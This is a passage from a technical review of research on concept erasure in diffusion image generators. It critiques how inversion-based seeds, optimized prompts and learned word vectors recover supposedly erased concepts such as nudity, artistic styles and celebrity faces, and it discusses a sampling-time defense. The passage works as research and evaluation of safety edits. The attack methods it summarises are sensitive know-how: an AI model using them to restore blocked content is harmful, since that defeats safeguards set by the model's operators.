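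The test would also give these scores if it couldn't detect missing knowledge. For tench, eight models, one unedited and the others edited in different ways, reconstruct the pictures with PSNR values within 0.01 dB of each other. Such close agreement suggests that the scores depend on something the models share, probably the encoder and decoder. Exact inversion would also recover the picture regardless of the model's weights, and the seed can hold all the information needed because it contains as many numbers as the compressed picture.

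PSNR and detection rates therefore can't separate the two explanations. If the test is insensitive, a model that lacks the concept of a church might also reach 28.7 dB and 96%. The original model serves as a positive control, showing the results for a model that has the concept. The study has no negative control, which would be a model known to lack the concept and should score poorly if the test is sound. It does include a check with one scrambled picture of a church.

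The hypothesis was meant to address this problem by requiring a likely seed as well as a good picture. The evidence therefore depends mostly on how likelihood is measured, and the relative distance is an unreliable measure of it.

### What moves the relative distance

A relative distance can be interpreted only by comparing it with the original model's value for the same concept. Before any erasure, that value ranges from 0.52 for tench to 2.17 for parachutes. By the study's interpretation, 0.52 would mean that the original model is faulty or that someone had erased tench through its name. The low value more likely reflects some property of the pictures.

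Overall, the erased models also compare oddly with the original. The erased model has a lower relative distance than the original in 30 of the 42 cases, a higher one in nine, and the same one to two decimals in three. Taken at face value, this would mean that erasure usually made the concept more likely, compared with other pictures, than before. Most of the differences are small, and the study gives no error bars, so many could be due to chance. ESD has a higher value than FMN for five of the six concepts, which hints that the ratio may depend slightly on the strength of erasure. But for churches, garbage trucks and tench, ESD still has a lower value than the unedited model.

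Another weakness is that the ratio falls when an edit damages the reference images, as the largest differences show. The table gives distances from random noise for some of the nudity models.

| Model | Nudity seeds (NLL units) | Photograph seeds (NLL units) | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 536 | 458 | 1.37 |
| ESD | 531 | 441 | 1.45 |
| SalUn | 639 | 543 | 1.39 |
| Scissorhands | 1,446 | 1,614 | 0.80 |
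| EraseDiff | 1,251 | 1,702 | 0.54 |

ESD barely moves either set of seeds. EraseDiff more than doubles the distance between the nudity seeds and random noise, which fits the hypothesis. But the photographs' seeds move even further, so the relative distance drops from 1.37 to 0.54. Scissorhands shows the same pattern. The ratios alone would suggest that EraseDiff kept nudity more accessible than any other method did, even though its nudity seeds lie more than twice as far from random noise as ESD's.

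Rusanovsky and colleagues have good reason to use reference images, because a model that handles every picture badly hasn't selectively forgotten nudity. But their ratio can't distinguish such general damage from a concept that stayed likely, and a fair comparison needs both distances for both models. With EraseDiff, the nudity seeds average 24,400, almost 13 standard deviations above the average for random noise. A random seed would almost never be that long. The rebuilt pictures still reach 34.13 dB and the detector finds nudity in all of them, but under the hypothesis, an erased model can still produce good pictures from unlikely seeds.

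The Scissorhands results show that the ratio can move in either direction. For garbage trucks, it drops from 1.98 to 1.05 because the trucks' seeds move closer to random noise while the photographs' seeds move away. For tench, it rises from 0.52 to 1.03 because the fish's seeds move away much more than the photographs' seeds. This is the largest relative increase over the original among all 42 results, although 1.03 on its own looks like a failure to erase. Picture quality doesn't change in either case.

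The EMD also ignores direction. In the original model, the Van Gogh seeds lie 578 units from random noise and the photographs' seeds lie 435 units from it, but the two sets are 867 units apart. This is possible only if the seeds in one set are mostly too long, which makes them less likely than random noise, and those in the other are mostly too short, which makes them more likely. The tables don't show which set is which. A relative distance of 1.76 for Van Gogh could therefore mean that the style's seeds are either less or more likely than those of photographs, and it would count as evidence of forgetting only if they are less likely.

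Finally, part of the distance is unrelated to what a model has learned. If the original model generated the target images, then each one came from a random seed, and recovering those seeds exactly would bring the distance close to zero. But the original model's seeds lie 536 units from random noise for nudity and 673 units for parachutes, about six and seven times the standard deviation of random seeds. A missing concept can't explain this if the model generated the images itself, but inversion errors could, as could a difference between the sampler settings used to generate the images and those used to invert them.

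### Other inversion methods and a newer model

The choice of inversion method also changes the scores. Rusanovsky and colleagues repeated the nudity experiment with null-text inversion on the original model and four erased ones.

| Model | PSNR (dB) | Detected | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.08 | 99% | 1.15 |
| FMN | 30.16 | 99% | 1.11 |
| UCE | 30.02 | 98% | 1.15 |
| Scissorhands | 28.92 | 97% | 0.78 |
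| SalUn | 26.98 | 86% | 1.16 |

They attribute the lower quality to the inversion method and say that their analysis still holds. That's partly fair, since every model still rebuilds most of the nudity. However, the erased models now match the original less closely. SalUn scores 3.1 dB and 13 percentage points of detection below the original, whereas with ReNoise it was only 0.16 dB lower and had the same detection rate. The less accurate method thus reveals a difference between the models that the more accurate one doesn't show.

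The cause of this difference isn't clear. SalUn may have lost some of its ability to draw nudity, and ReNoise may compensate by finding a better-fitting seed. Or the edit may have made the denoiser's predictions change more abruptly from step to step, which would hurt a method that begins with plain DDIM inversion even if the model could still draw nudity as well as before. Results for photographs under the same method would help to decide between these explanations, but the study gives picture quality only for the erased concept.

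The seeds also score differently under the two inversion methods. In the original model, the distance between the nudity seeds and random noise is 536 units with ReNoise and 847 with null-text inversion, even though the pictures are the same. The study's plots also show the NLL falling sharply as ReNoise rounds are added, by roughly 2,000 units in the original model, or more than 20 standard deviations of random noise. Rusanovsky and colleagues chose five rounds partly to avoid this drop, because it made the likelihoods hard to analyze. The likelihood they report for a seed therefore depends on the inversion method and its settings as well as the model.

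They also tried Flux, a newer image generator that uses a transformer as its denoiser, with an inversion method made for such models. The original Flux reconstructed images of nudity at 35.77 dB and parachutes at 34.02 dB, and versions edited with an adaptation of UCE came within 0.01 dB of both. After editing, the relative distance fell from 0.76 to 0.57 for nudity and rose from 0.59 to 0.75 for parachutes. This extends the finding to another architecture, but it's a weak test of erasure because earlier work, as Rusanovsky and colleagues note, had already found this adaptation ineffective. The relative distance for parachutes before editing was 0.59 in Flux and 2.17 in Stable Diffusion v1.4, so relative distances from different models aren't comparable.

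### What the test requires

Rusanovsky and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes white-box access, because inversion requires the model's weights. They say this may limit how far the results generalize, but argue that it allows a controlled study of what an erased model can reconstruct. Anyone can download the weights of Stable Diffusion v1.4, but a user of a service that accepts only a prompt and draws the seed itself could neither compute the inverted seed nor enter it.

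The test also requires an existing picture of the concept. Inverting a nude image and running the model from the resulting seed gives back approximately the same image. Rusanovsky and colleagues use this procedure to argue that the picture still lies in a plausible part of the model's range after the edit. Reconstruction alone can't establish this, so the argument depends on the seed being likely, and on likelihood being a good guide to what the model would produce from random seeds. They don't present the procedure as an attack on erasure methods, and they distinguish it from work that searches for prompts to produce new pictures of an erased concept. The same study also finds many different seeds for a single picture, but each of those searches starts with the picture too.

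## Does recovery depend on the prompt, the erasure method or access to the weights?

Rusanovsky and colleagues gave the model each picture's caption and computed each seed on the erased model. In later work, Weng and colleagues varied the prompt and also tried seeds from the original model, while Xiang and colleagues dropped the text and tested twelve erasure methods. Recovery was highest with null text and seeds computed on the erased model. Adding a prompt usually lowered recovery, and seeds from the original model worked much better on some erased models than on others.

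### Four prompts and two sources of seeds

In M-ErasureBench (December 2025), Weng and colleagues used ESD, UCE and Receler to remove the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 image dataset from Stable Diffusion v1.4: airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. They generated 150 target images per class with the original model, inverted these images with plain DDIM inversion, and regenerated them with the erased model, using 50 DDIM steps and a guidance scale of 7.5. They then used the object detector GroundingDINO to check whether the regenerated images contained the erased concept.

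They used four prompts: the null text, "image", "object" and the concept's name. They computed the seeds either on the erased model ("own seeds" in the table) or on the original model and then transferred them to the erased one. The table gives recovery rates in percent, averaged over the ten classes.

| Prompt | ESD, own seeds | ESD, transferred | UCE, own seeds | UCE, transferred | Receler, own seeds | Receler, transferred |
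|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null text | 92.9 | 57.3 | 94.9 | 95.2 | 94.4 | 79.0 |
| "image" | 70.7 | 40.7 | 74.7 | 58.9 | 77.3 | 44.8 |
| "object" | 55.7 | 53.1 | 47.9 | 36.9 | 56.9 | 54.4 |
| Concept's name | 57.5 | 39.5 | 91.2 | 34.7 | 59.7 | 28.0 |

Every figure is higher than the same model's rate with ordinary prompts and random seeds (26.5% for ESD, 18.5% for UCE and 15.0% for Receler). The detector found the concept in only 96.1% of the target images themselves, so the null-text results with own seeds are close to the highest possible.

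### What transferred seeds add

UCE barely changes under null text, probably because it edits only how the model processes text and doesn't target the null text. Without a prompt, the edited model should therefore behave almost like the original, and a seed computed on one should work on the other. The rates of 94.9% and 95.2% fit this explanation. They also provide a rough baseline for the original model, for which Weng and colleagues report no inversion results.

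ESD changes the model's behavior under null text much more. A seed that produces an airplane in the original model often doesn't produce one in the ESD model, and average recovery drops to 57.3%. Recovery is 81.3% for automobiles and frogs but 30.0% for trucks. Computing new seeds on the ESD model raises the average to 92.9%. Either the model can still generate the concept from different seeds, or inversion can fit a seed to almost any network.

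Transferred seeds help with this ambiguity because they weren't fitted to the edited model. There is no obvious reason an unrelated network would follow the original model's path from seed to picture, so when a transferred seed works, the edited model must still behave much like the original along that path. Receler's 79.0% with transferred seeds is therefore stronger evidence of retained ability than its 94.4%. A failed transfer is harder to interpret, because the edit may have moved the path without removing the ability.

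Transfer also reduces the need for access to the edited weights. The original weights of Stable Diffusion v1.4 are public, so someone could use them to compute a seed, though they would still need a way to enter that seed into the edited model.

Weng and colleagues also computed seeds on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and used them on the erased v1.4 models under null text. Recovery was 89.9% for ESD, 78.1% for UCE and 90.5% for Receler. Surprisingly, for ESD and Receler these seeds worked better than seeds from v1.4, the exact model that had been edited. Weng and colleagues suggest that the mismatch between versions puts the seeds outside the regions where the erased model learned to suppress the concept. They also write that recovery was consistently higher than with v1.4 seeds, but for UCE it was 17 points lower. Their explanation doesn't cover this drop, which is what a version mismatch would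 normally cause.

### Why almost any word lowers recovery

With ESD and Receler, the word "object" reduces recovery about as much as the concept's name does. This suggests that the edit's resistance to the name does not cause the loss, because if it did, a generic word should reduce recovery less.

Guidance is a more likely cause. It has no effect under null text, but with any other prompt a scale of 7.5 amplifies the prompt's effect. Weng and colleagues' inversion formula contains no guidance, so the sampler probably left the path that inversion had traced. Testing the original model with the prompt "object" would show how much of the loss is unrelated to erasure.

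UCE is the exception, with 91.2% recovery under the concept's name and only 47.9% under "object". This makes sense if the edit mapped the name to a substitute close to the null text. The name would then barely change the edited model's predictions, leaving guidance little to amplify. The results with transferred seeds support this explanation, assuming that Weng and colleagues used the same prompt for inversion and sampling. The name would then have affected the original model's predictions during inversion but had almost no effect on the edited model's during sampling. This mismatch would explain why recovery dropped to 34.7%.

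### Replacing part of the latent

Weng and colleagues also propose a defense called IRECE, which changes the sampling process instead of the weights:

1. Start sampling from the inverted seed and stop at step 781 of 1,000, when the latent is still mostly noise.
2. Use cross-attention to measure how strongly each location responds to the concept's name, and add up the results from all layers.
3. Mark every location that scores at least 0.4, and replace the latent there with fresh random noise.
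4. Continue sampling as usual.

Intervening earlier disrupts the whole picture because its structure has not yet formed. Replacing the region too late leaves too few steps to blend it with its surroundings.

With own seeds and null text, IRECE lowered average recovery from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler and from 94.9% to 54.5% for UCE. The effect depended heavily on the class. For ESD, truck recovery fell from 90.7% to 9.3%, but automobile recovery fell only from 98.0% to 62.7%. Some objects disappeared into the background, while others turned into something else. All three averages with IRECE remained above the rates for ordinary prompts with random seeds.

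Replacing part of the latent often removes the object, which fits the idea that the seed carries much of the information about it. The results are weaker evidence about how much of the concept the erased models retain. Under null text, even the original model wouldn't necessarily put an airplane back into an empty patch of sky, and Weng and colleagues don't report testing it. As a defense, IRECE protects only a service that controls the sampling, because anyone who has the weights can sample without it.

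### Twelve methods without any text

TINA (Xiang et al., CVPR 2026) and its extension TINA+ (August 2026) compute seeds on the erased model under null text. Xiang and colleagues added a penalty on small latents to TINA+ after finding that even an untrained network could pass the test without it.

Xiang and colleagues compared their seeds with several text-based attacks. One of the most successful was UnlearnDiffAtk, the prompt search from *To Generate or Not?*. It adds optimized tokens to the prompt, five for nudity and three for other concepts, chosen so that the erased model denoises a target image well. Like TINA+, it needs the target image and the erased model's weights.

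The table gives recovery rates in percent. The object columns show averages over churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench. A dash marks a combination that Xiang and colleagues did not report.

| Erasure method | Nudity, text | Nudity, TINA+ | Van Gogh, text | Van Gogh, TINA+ | Objects, text | Objects, TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 76 | 86 | 32 | 60 | 50.5 | 78 |
| FMN | 98 | 100 | 56 | 70 | 99.5 | 89.5 |
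| UCE | 79 | 97 | – | – | – | – |
| AC | – | – | 77 | 72 | – | – |
| MACE | 82 | 93 | 56 | 72 | – | – |
| SPM | – | – | 88 | 74 | 89 | 86.5 |
| RECE | 63 | 93 | 64 | 72 | – | – |
| SalUn | 13 | 74 | – | – | 49 | 82.5 |
| EraseDiff | – | – | – | – | 43.5 | 84.5 |
| Scissorhands | – | – | – | – | 10 | 86 |
| AdvUnlearn | 23 | 92 | 2 | 68 | 8.5 | 85 |
| STEREO | 25 | 97 | 0 | 46 | 6 | 72.5 |

The text attack's success rate ranges from 0% to nearly 100%, depending mostly on the erasure method. TINA+ succeeds 68% to 100% of the time in all but two cases. The gap between the two attacks is largest for AdvUnlearn and STEREO, which were trained to resist attacks through text, and for Scissorhands. But optimized prompts recovered more objects than TINA+ from FMN and SPM, and more Van Gogh pictures from AC and SPM.

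The original TINA gave similar results for Van Gogh. Its recovery rate was 70% on ESD, 44% on STEREO and between 70% and 80% on the other six methods. For tench, it was between 68% and 78% on the five methods tested. TINA+'s rates for nudity are much higher than TINA's, for example 97% compared with 81% on STEREO, but the two studies probably used different pictures. The percentages for TINA and the optimized prompts match a set of 142 images, while those for TINA+ match a set of 118.

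### Comparing a seed with a few words

A seed attack supplies far more information than a prompt attack. Stable Diffusion's text encoder has a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens, so three added tokens carry fewer than 50 bits. That isn't enough to describe a particular church in detail, so the erased model has to supply most of its appearance. A seed contains 16,384 numbers that the optimizer has adjusted to fit one target image. Recovering an erased concept with optimized tokens is therefore better evidence that the model still stores it than recovering it with a seed.

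The results for STEREO therefore don't prove that it only cuts the link between words and pictures. Xiang and colleagues draw that conclusion because text attacks on STEREO fail and TINA+ succeeds, but the same pattern could arise if STEREO had removed some visual knowledge and the seeds had made up for the loss.

The evidence that the model retains erased concepts is stronger for AdvUnlearn, because another attack, CCE, also recovers them. CCE learns a new word vector from pictures of the erased concept, then uses it in prompts with random seeds. In the TINA experiments, it recovered nudity from AdvUnlearn in 77% of images, close to TINA's 79%, and Van Gogh in 44%. The learned vector doesn't specify a particular picture, so the model must still be able to draw nudity. Against STEREO, CCE recovered nudity in only 17% of images, Van Gogh in 4% and tench in 2%.

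For Van Gogh, CCE mainly produced portraits of the painter instead of pictures in his style, so the low rates for that concept may partly reflect a bad choice of vector.

### Which methods resisted most?

Xiang and colleagues don't report TINA+ recovery rates for the original model, so a result such as 72% is hard to judge. The rates for AdvUnlearn may be a substitute. If Xiang and colleagues tested the version of AdvUnlearn that edits only the text encoder, its denoiser is unchanged and should behave almost normally under null text. Its rates of 92% for nudity, 68% for Van Gogh and 85% for objects would then be roughly the original model's rates.

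Most methods come close to these rates or exceed them. STEREO's rate is clearly lower for objects, at 72.5%, and with 200 target images a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. STEREO also has the lowest rate for Van Gogh, but that comparison uses only 50 images. For nudity, however, STEREO's rate is 97%, and SalUn is the most resistant method at 74%. SalUn was also the outlier when Rusanovsky and colleagues repeated their nudity experiment with null-text inversion, so both studies indicate that its edit affects nudity differently.

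These low rates are the most likely signs in the data of lost visual knowledge. STEREO's failed Van Gogh reconstructions keep the composition but lose the brushwork and colors. Xiang and colleagues suggest that STEREO's adversarial training may have disturbed the model's internal representation of the style. However, an edit could make the denoiser harder to invert without removing visual knowledge.

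The same erasure method can have quite different effects on closely related concepts, such as the faces of different celebrities. Xiang and colleagues erased three celebrities and tested 50 pictures of each. With ESD, TINA+ recovered Taylor Swift in 96% of cases, Elon Musk in 98% and Adam Lambert in 94%, rates similar to those of the optimized prompts. With STEREO, none of the five text attacks recovered any of the three people, but TINA+ still recovered Swift in 94% of cases, Musk in 46% and Lambert in 64%.

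The approach also works on a model with a different architecture from Stable Diffusion's. Xiang and colleagues used ESD to erase parachutes from PixArt, an image generator whose denoiser is a transformer. Ordinary prompts then produced no parachutes, but TINA+ recovered the parachute from 42 of 50 targets. This result covers only one concept and one erasure method.

For further evidence, Xiang and colleagues plotted the denoiser's internal activations in the erased models as it processed 50 seeds for each of the four objects. The seeds showed little grouping by concept, but the activations formed four clear clusters. The researchers took this as a sign that the seeds activate remaining knowledge of each concept. But each object had its own edited model, so the clusters could also reflect differences between the four networks. Running all the seeds through the same network would distinguish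 between these explanations.

### Do captions block inversion, and does null text break it?

The studies disagree about which prompts make inversion work. Xiang and colleagues say that inversion fails with captions because the erased model resists them, and that plain DDIM inversion under null text is too inaccurate. But Rusanovsky and colleagues succeeded with captions, and Weng and colleagues with plain null-text inversion. The disagreement about plain null-text inversion also matters for *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025), which uses DDIM inversion to compare erasure methods.

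All the results in this table are for ESD. The ReNoise result comes from Rusanovsky and colleagues, the ten-class result from Weng and colleagues, and the other three from TINA. EasyInv is another inversion method meant to reduce the errors of plain DDIM inversion.

| Inversion method | Prompt | Concept | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReNoise | Caption | Tench | 78% |
| Plain DDIM | Caption | Tench | 30% |
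| EasyInv | Null text | Tench | 24% |
| TINA | Null text | Tench | 70% |
| Plain DDIM | Null text | Ten CIFAR-10 classes | 92.9% |

ReNoise's 78% equals the rate for the original model in the same study, so ESD does not generally block inversion with a caption. The 30% from plain DDIM could be due to a less accurate inversion, strong guidance or both. Xiang and colleagues generated their images at a guidance scale of 7.5, which magnifies errors whenever there is a prompt. Weng and colleagues used the same scale, and their ESD results fell sharply even with the word "object". With ReNoise, the rebuilt tench pictures reached 31.4 dB, so sampling must have followed the inversion path closely. Resistance to the concept's name may also contribute to the 30% result, but that result alone can't separate its effect from those of inversion error and guidance.

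A difference in samplers might explain the disagreement over null text. Guidance can't, because it has no effect with null text. Weng and colleagues used DDIM for both inversion and generation. Xiang and colleagues inverted with DDIM but generated the images with a linear multistep sampler, which combines noise predictions from several recent steps. Solving the DDIM equation exactly guarantees a return to the original picture only if DDIM also generates the image, so changing samplers adds an error that even perfect inversion can't remove.

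The teams also set different standards for success. GroundingDINO has to detect an airplane somewhere in the picture, and a blurred one may be enough. For tench, Xiang and colleagues used an image classifier that chooses among 1,000 categories, so a vague fish might be labeled as another species or as something else. Their examples show that plain null-text inversion keeps the rough layout of a picture but blurs local detail, which could be enough to pass the detector but not the classifier.

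Loss of detail matters even more for a style, because brushwork is much of what makes a picture look like a Van Gogh. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a different test and found a similar divide between objects and styles. They added directions from the original model's internal activations to the erased model's activations. This restored bicycles in every test image for four of the five erasure methods they tried, but Van Gogh's style in at most 15%.

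Part of that difference comes from the style detector. Shi and colleagues found Van Gogh's style in only 68% of the original model's own images, compared with 100% for bicycles. Rusanovsky and colleagues used a different detector and found the style in 88% of the images each model rebuilt, whether or not the model had been edited. Their more accurate inversion evidently preserved enough brushwork for the style to be detected, so inversion can recover styles.

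The claim that plain null-text inversion fails is therefore too broad. The method seems to work for common objects when success only means that a detector finds them, and to fail more often when success depends on fine detail. Later results from Xiang and colleagues also count against the claim, since plain null-text inversion reproduced many targets even on an untrained network. None of the three teams changed the sampler, detector and concept one at a time, so the relative importance of these factors is unknown. A direct check would be to rebuild the tench pictures with plain null-text inversion and DDIM sampling, then score them with both the detector and the classifier.

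## Does a likely seed mean the model still gives the concept probability?

Finding a likely seed shows that one point of ordinary density leads to a picture of the concept. The concept's probability mass, $p_\theta(c)$ as defined earlier, is the chance that a randomly drawn seed leads to any such picture. An edit can reduce this chance a thousandfold without changing the density at a seed that still produces the concept. Studies that count pictures of the concept generated from random seeds also find large differences between erased models that inversion barely distinguishes.

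### One seed and all seeds

In a simplified example, a model's seed is a single number drawn from the standard normal distribution. Before erasure, every seed above 1 produces an image of a church, so the probability of a church is 15.9%. After erasure, only seeds between 1.000 and 1.001 do. The density there is about 0.242 and the interval is 0.001 wide, so the probability is about 0.024%, roughly 650 times smaller. Getting one church would take about 4,100 random draws on average.

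Inversion would still find a seed for a church. The seed 1.0005 has the same density before and after the edit, and its NLL of 1.42 equals the average for random draws. The average NLL of all church seeds was 2.18 before erasure, because many seeds above 1 lay far out in the tail. It is lower after erasure, so churches look more likely when judged by their seeds.

Trained models can also give high density to a region that has little probability mass. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) examined models trained on small pictures of clothing. These models give handwritten digits a higher density than clothing but never generate digits. The paper explains this with the informal rule that mass equals density times volume. If the digits occupy an extremely thin region, the density there can be high while the mass stays close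 to zero.

They illustrate this with two clouds of points in three dimensions. The main cloud is a flat disc of width $\sigma$ and thickness $\varepsilon$, and the other is a needle of length $\sigma$ and thickness $\varepsilon$ that holds a small share $\delta$ of the mass. The needle's peak density is higher than the disc's whenever $\varepsilon<\sigma\delta$. With $\sigma=1$, $\delta=0.001$ and $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the density at the needle's center is ten times that of the disc, although only one draw in a thousand lands in the needle.

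### What the seed's density leaves out

For a fixed prompt, a model's density for an image depends on the seed and on how the model stretches the space around it. If the map between images and seeds is smooth and invertible, the change-of-variables formula gives

$$\log p_\theta(z_0)=\log\mathcal N(z_T;0,I)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial z_T}{\partial z_0}\right|$$

Here $z_0$ is the image's latent and $z_T$ is its seed. The determinant is the factor by which the image-to-seed map scales a small volume around $z_0$. When the map sends a large set of images to a small set of seeds, the determinant is small and each image has a low density.

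In the church example, let positions on a second line stand for pictures, with churches filling a stretch one unit long. If the surviving seeds cover this stretch evenly, moving the seed by 0.001 moves the picture by one unit. The slope of the image-to-seed map is therefore 0.001, and its logarithm is −6.9. Adding the seed's log-density of −1.42 gives −8.3, a density of 0.00024 for each church. Multiplying this by the length of the stretch gives the mass of 0.024% again. The narrowing affects only the second term, the logarithm of the slope, and the NLL that Rusanovsky and colleagues report includes only the first.

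Yang Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, showed how to compute the second term for a diffusion model. They replace the random process that adds and removes noise with a deterministic one, the probability-flow equation, which produces the same distribution of latents at every noise level. Each latent then follows a smooth path to its seed, and DDIM takes discrete steps along a path of this kind. If $f_\theta$ is the velocity along the path as the noise level rises, then

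$$\log p_\theta(z_0)=\log p_T(z_T)+\int_0^T\nabla\!\cdot f_\theta(z_t,t)\,dt$$

The divergence $\nabla\cdot f_\theta$ measures how quickly neighboring paths spread apart. Computing it exactly would take a separate derivative for each of the 16,384 entries, so Yang Song and colleagues estimate it by multiplying the matrix of derivatives by a random vector on both sides. This takes about as much compute as one evaluation of $f_\theta$, and averaging over enough random vectors makes the estimate as accurate as they want. On 32×32-pixel pictures, they measured an average of 3.28 bits per number for one standard diffusion model.

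Detecting erasure from likelihoods would require a precise estimate. If erasure made church pictures a thousand times less probable, with the loss spread evenly over all of them, each picture's log-density would fall by 6.9. The seeds' negative log-likelihood has a standard deviation of about 90 among random draws, and inversion shifts it by hundreds more. Even if the loss appeared in the seed's density, it would be very hard to detect from the scores.

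Inverting a picture can also produce a seed with an ordinary NLL when the picture came from an extremely unlikely seed, so the NLL alone doesn't show how likely the original seed was. Rusanovsky and colleagues generated a picture from a seed with an NLL of about 80 million, which implies a length about 100 times the normal one. Inverting the picture gave a seed with an NLL of about 24,000, similar to many other inverted seeds. They note that the inverted seed rebuilt the picture poorly, at 19.6 dB, so it would fail their quality threshold.

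Even the full density of an image does not measure how much probability the model gives a concept. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, steered diffusion models toward images of very high density and got cartoon-like drawings, blurry pictures and blank images. Ordinary sampling almost never returns such images, and the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring a picture raised its density. On a set of faces, the models' likelihood estimates were 97% correlated with the amount of information in the image. A parachute against a plain sky may therefore have a higher density than a brick church for reasons unrelated to erasure. Comparing the same picture in the original and erased models avoids this problem.

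### The likeliest seed draws badly

Rusanovsky and colleagues show that the seed with the highest density, an array of zeros, works badly. They scale one random seed to different lengths and generate a picture from each with the caption "cat".

| Seed length | 0 | 100 | 128 | 150 | 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 15,000 | 20,000 | 23,200 | 26,300 | 31,200 |

A length of 128 is normal. They explain the failure at zero by the model's training, which almost certainly never included such a seed.

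Random draws almost never land in the region of highest density because its volume is so small. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (2022), nearly all the mass of a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions lies in a thin shell at a distance of about $\sqrt d$ from the center. This shell is called the typical set. Seeds for Stable Diffusion v1.4 have 16,384 dimensions, so the shell is at a distance of $\sqrt{16{,}384}=128$, and the length of a random seed varies by only about 0.7. A seed of length 120 has $e^{992}$ times the density of one of length 128, but a shell at 128 has $e^{1057}$ times the volume of an equally thin shell at 120. The shell at 128 therefore holds about $e^{65}$ times as much mass.

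A seed can have the right length without being typical. A seed whose entries all equal 1 has a length of exactly 128 and an average NLL, though no random draw would look like it. Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024), in *Linear combinations of latents in generative models*, tried constant seeds of the most likely length in two versions of Stable Diffusion, and neither produced a proper picture. Random seeds rescaled to the same length worked normally.

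They also inverted 200 photographs and applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distribution of a seed's values with a normal distribution. With few inversion steps, most seeds had p-values of $10^{-50}$ or lower. With many steps, the p-values were often as high as those random seeds can have. But many seeds that rebuilt their photographs accurately still failed the test, and mixing such seeds often produced poor images.

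Like the density, this test doesn't depend on where each value sits in the seed, so it can miss a spatial pattern. *Addressing degeneracies in latent interpolation for diffusion models* (2025) reports another departure from randomness, a small bias in each channel's average value. This bias is easy to miss in one seed, but it grows when many seeds are averaged and rescaled to normal length, and can badly degrade the resulting pictures.

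### Many seeds for one picture

Rusanovsky and colleagues also looked for several seeds that all rebuild the same picture. They chose five pictures of each concept, which they call query images, and at least ten unrelated photographs per query as support images. Their procedure, the sequential inversion block, works as follows:

1. Encode a support image, then adjust its latent until the decoder reproduces that image as closely as possible.
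2. Starting from this latent, adjust it again until the decoder produces the query image. The decoder searches use 3,000 optimization steps.
3. Invert the result through the erased model to get a seed.

They then generate a picture from the seed and compare it with the query. They also compare the seed with the one that ordinary inversion finds for the same query. Cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two seeds, is 0 for seeds that point the same way and 1 for seeds at right angles.

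The table summarizes the results in Rusanovsky and colleagues' supplement. The last column gives the expected distance between two seeds of length 128 whose cosine distance equals the original model's average.

| Concept | PSNR, erased (dB) | PSNR, original (dB) | Cosine distance, erased | Cosine distance, original | Distance, original | Distance expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 28.7–30.3 | 29.5 | 0.72–0.79 | 0.79 | 160.8 | 160.9 |
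| Churches | 22.9–23.5 | 23.0 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 147.3 | 143.7 |
| Parachutes | 27.6–29.4 | 28.1 | 0.79–0.80 | 0.80 | 162.6 | 161.9 |
| Tench | 27.1–28.3 | 27.4 | 0.73–0.74 | 0.74 | 157.0 | 155.7 |
| Garbage trucks | 22.9–24.2 | 23.8 | 0.69–0.71 | 0.71 | 155.7 | 152.5 |
| Van Gogh | 22.8–23.3 | 23.2 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 146.9 | 141.4 |

The rebuilt pictures are worse than with ordinary inversion. For churches, garbage trucks and Van Gogh, every model, including the original, falls below the study's 25 dB threshold for a good picture. The detector found a tench in 42% to 58% of the rebuilt pictures from erased models and in 50% of those from the original. With ordinary inversion, these rates were 76% to 78%.

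#### The sphere

Rusanovsky and colleagues observe that the new seeds are all almost the same distance from the query's ordinary seed. In their example, the mean distance is 152.14 with a standard deviation of 2.72, or about 2% of the mean. They conclude that the new seeds lie, with high probability, on a sphere around the ordinary seed.

This pattern follows from the seeds' lengths and angles. For two seeds of length $L$ with cosine distance $c$,

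$$\|z-z'\|=L\sqrt{2c}$$

If all the lengths are near 128 and the angles are similar, the distances must be similar too. The formula predicts the measured distances for nudity and parachutes to within 1%. Its prediction is furthest off for Van Gogh, where a length of 133 would fit better than 128. A length of 133 also agrees with the Van Gogh seeds' NLL scores, which differ from those of random noise by about 650 units. These seeds therefore seem too long, which would make them less likely than random ones.

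Unrelated random seeds form an even neater sphere around any one of them. Two such seeds are almost at right angles, so their cosine distance is about 1 and they lie about 181 apart. The distances from any one seed to the others have a standard deviation of about 0.9, or 0.5% of the typical distance. Such a narrow range is normal in 16,384 dimensions and doesn't indicate that the picture has a special region of seeds.

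Most points on the proposed sphere would also be useless as seeds. A random direction is nearly at right angles to the seed, so a random point 152 away from a seed of length 128 has a length of about 199. Its NLL would be about 34,800, higher than any in the "cat" example. Only the part of the sphere that crosses the typical set could contain ordinary seeds, and the experiment tested a handful of points there.

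The seeds are more alike than their distances suggest. In the largest search, Rusanovsky and colleagues found 1,000 seeds for one picture of a garbage truck in an ESD model. The average cosine distance between pairs was 0.71, which means an average cosine similarity of 0.29. For random seeds, the similarity averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.008. The mean of the 1,000 inverted seeds would have length 69, compared with 4 for 1,000 random seeds. The inverted seeds must therefore share a large component, which presumably carries information about the truck, along with any bias that inversion adds.

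#### Where the variety comes from

The variety probably comes from the image decoder. The first two steps of the sequential inversion block use only the decoder, and they produce a different latent from each support image. The third step applies the same inversion procedure to each latent. Under the exact probability-flow equation, each latent has exactly one seed, so different seeds can come only from different latents. In practice, inversion is approximate and could add some variety or enlarge existing differences. Measuring the distances between the latents after step 2 would show how much variety exists before the denoiser is used, but the study reports distances only between the final seeds.

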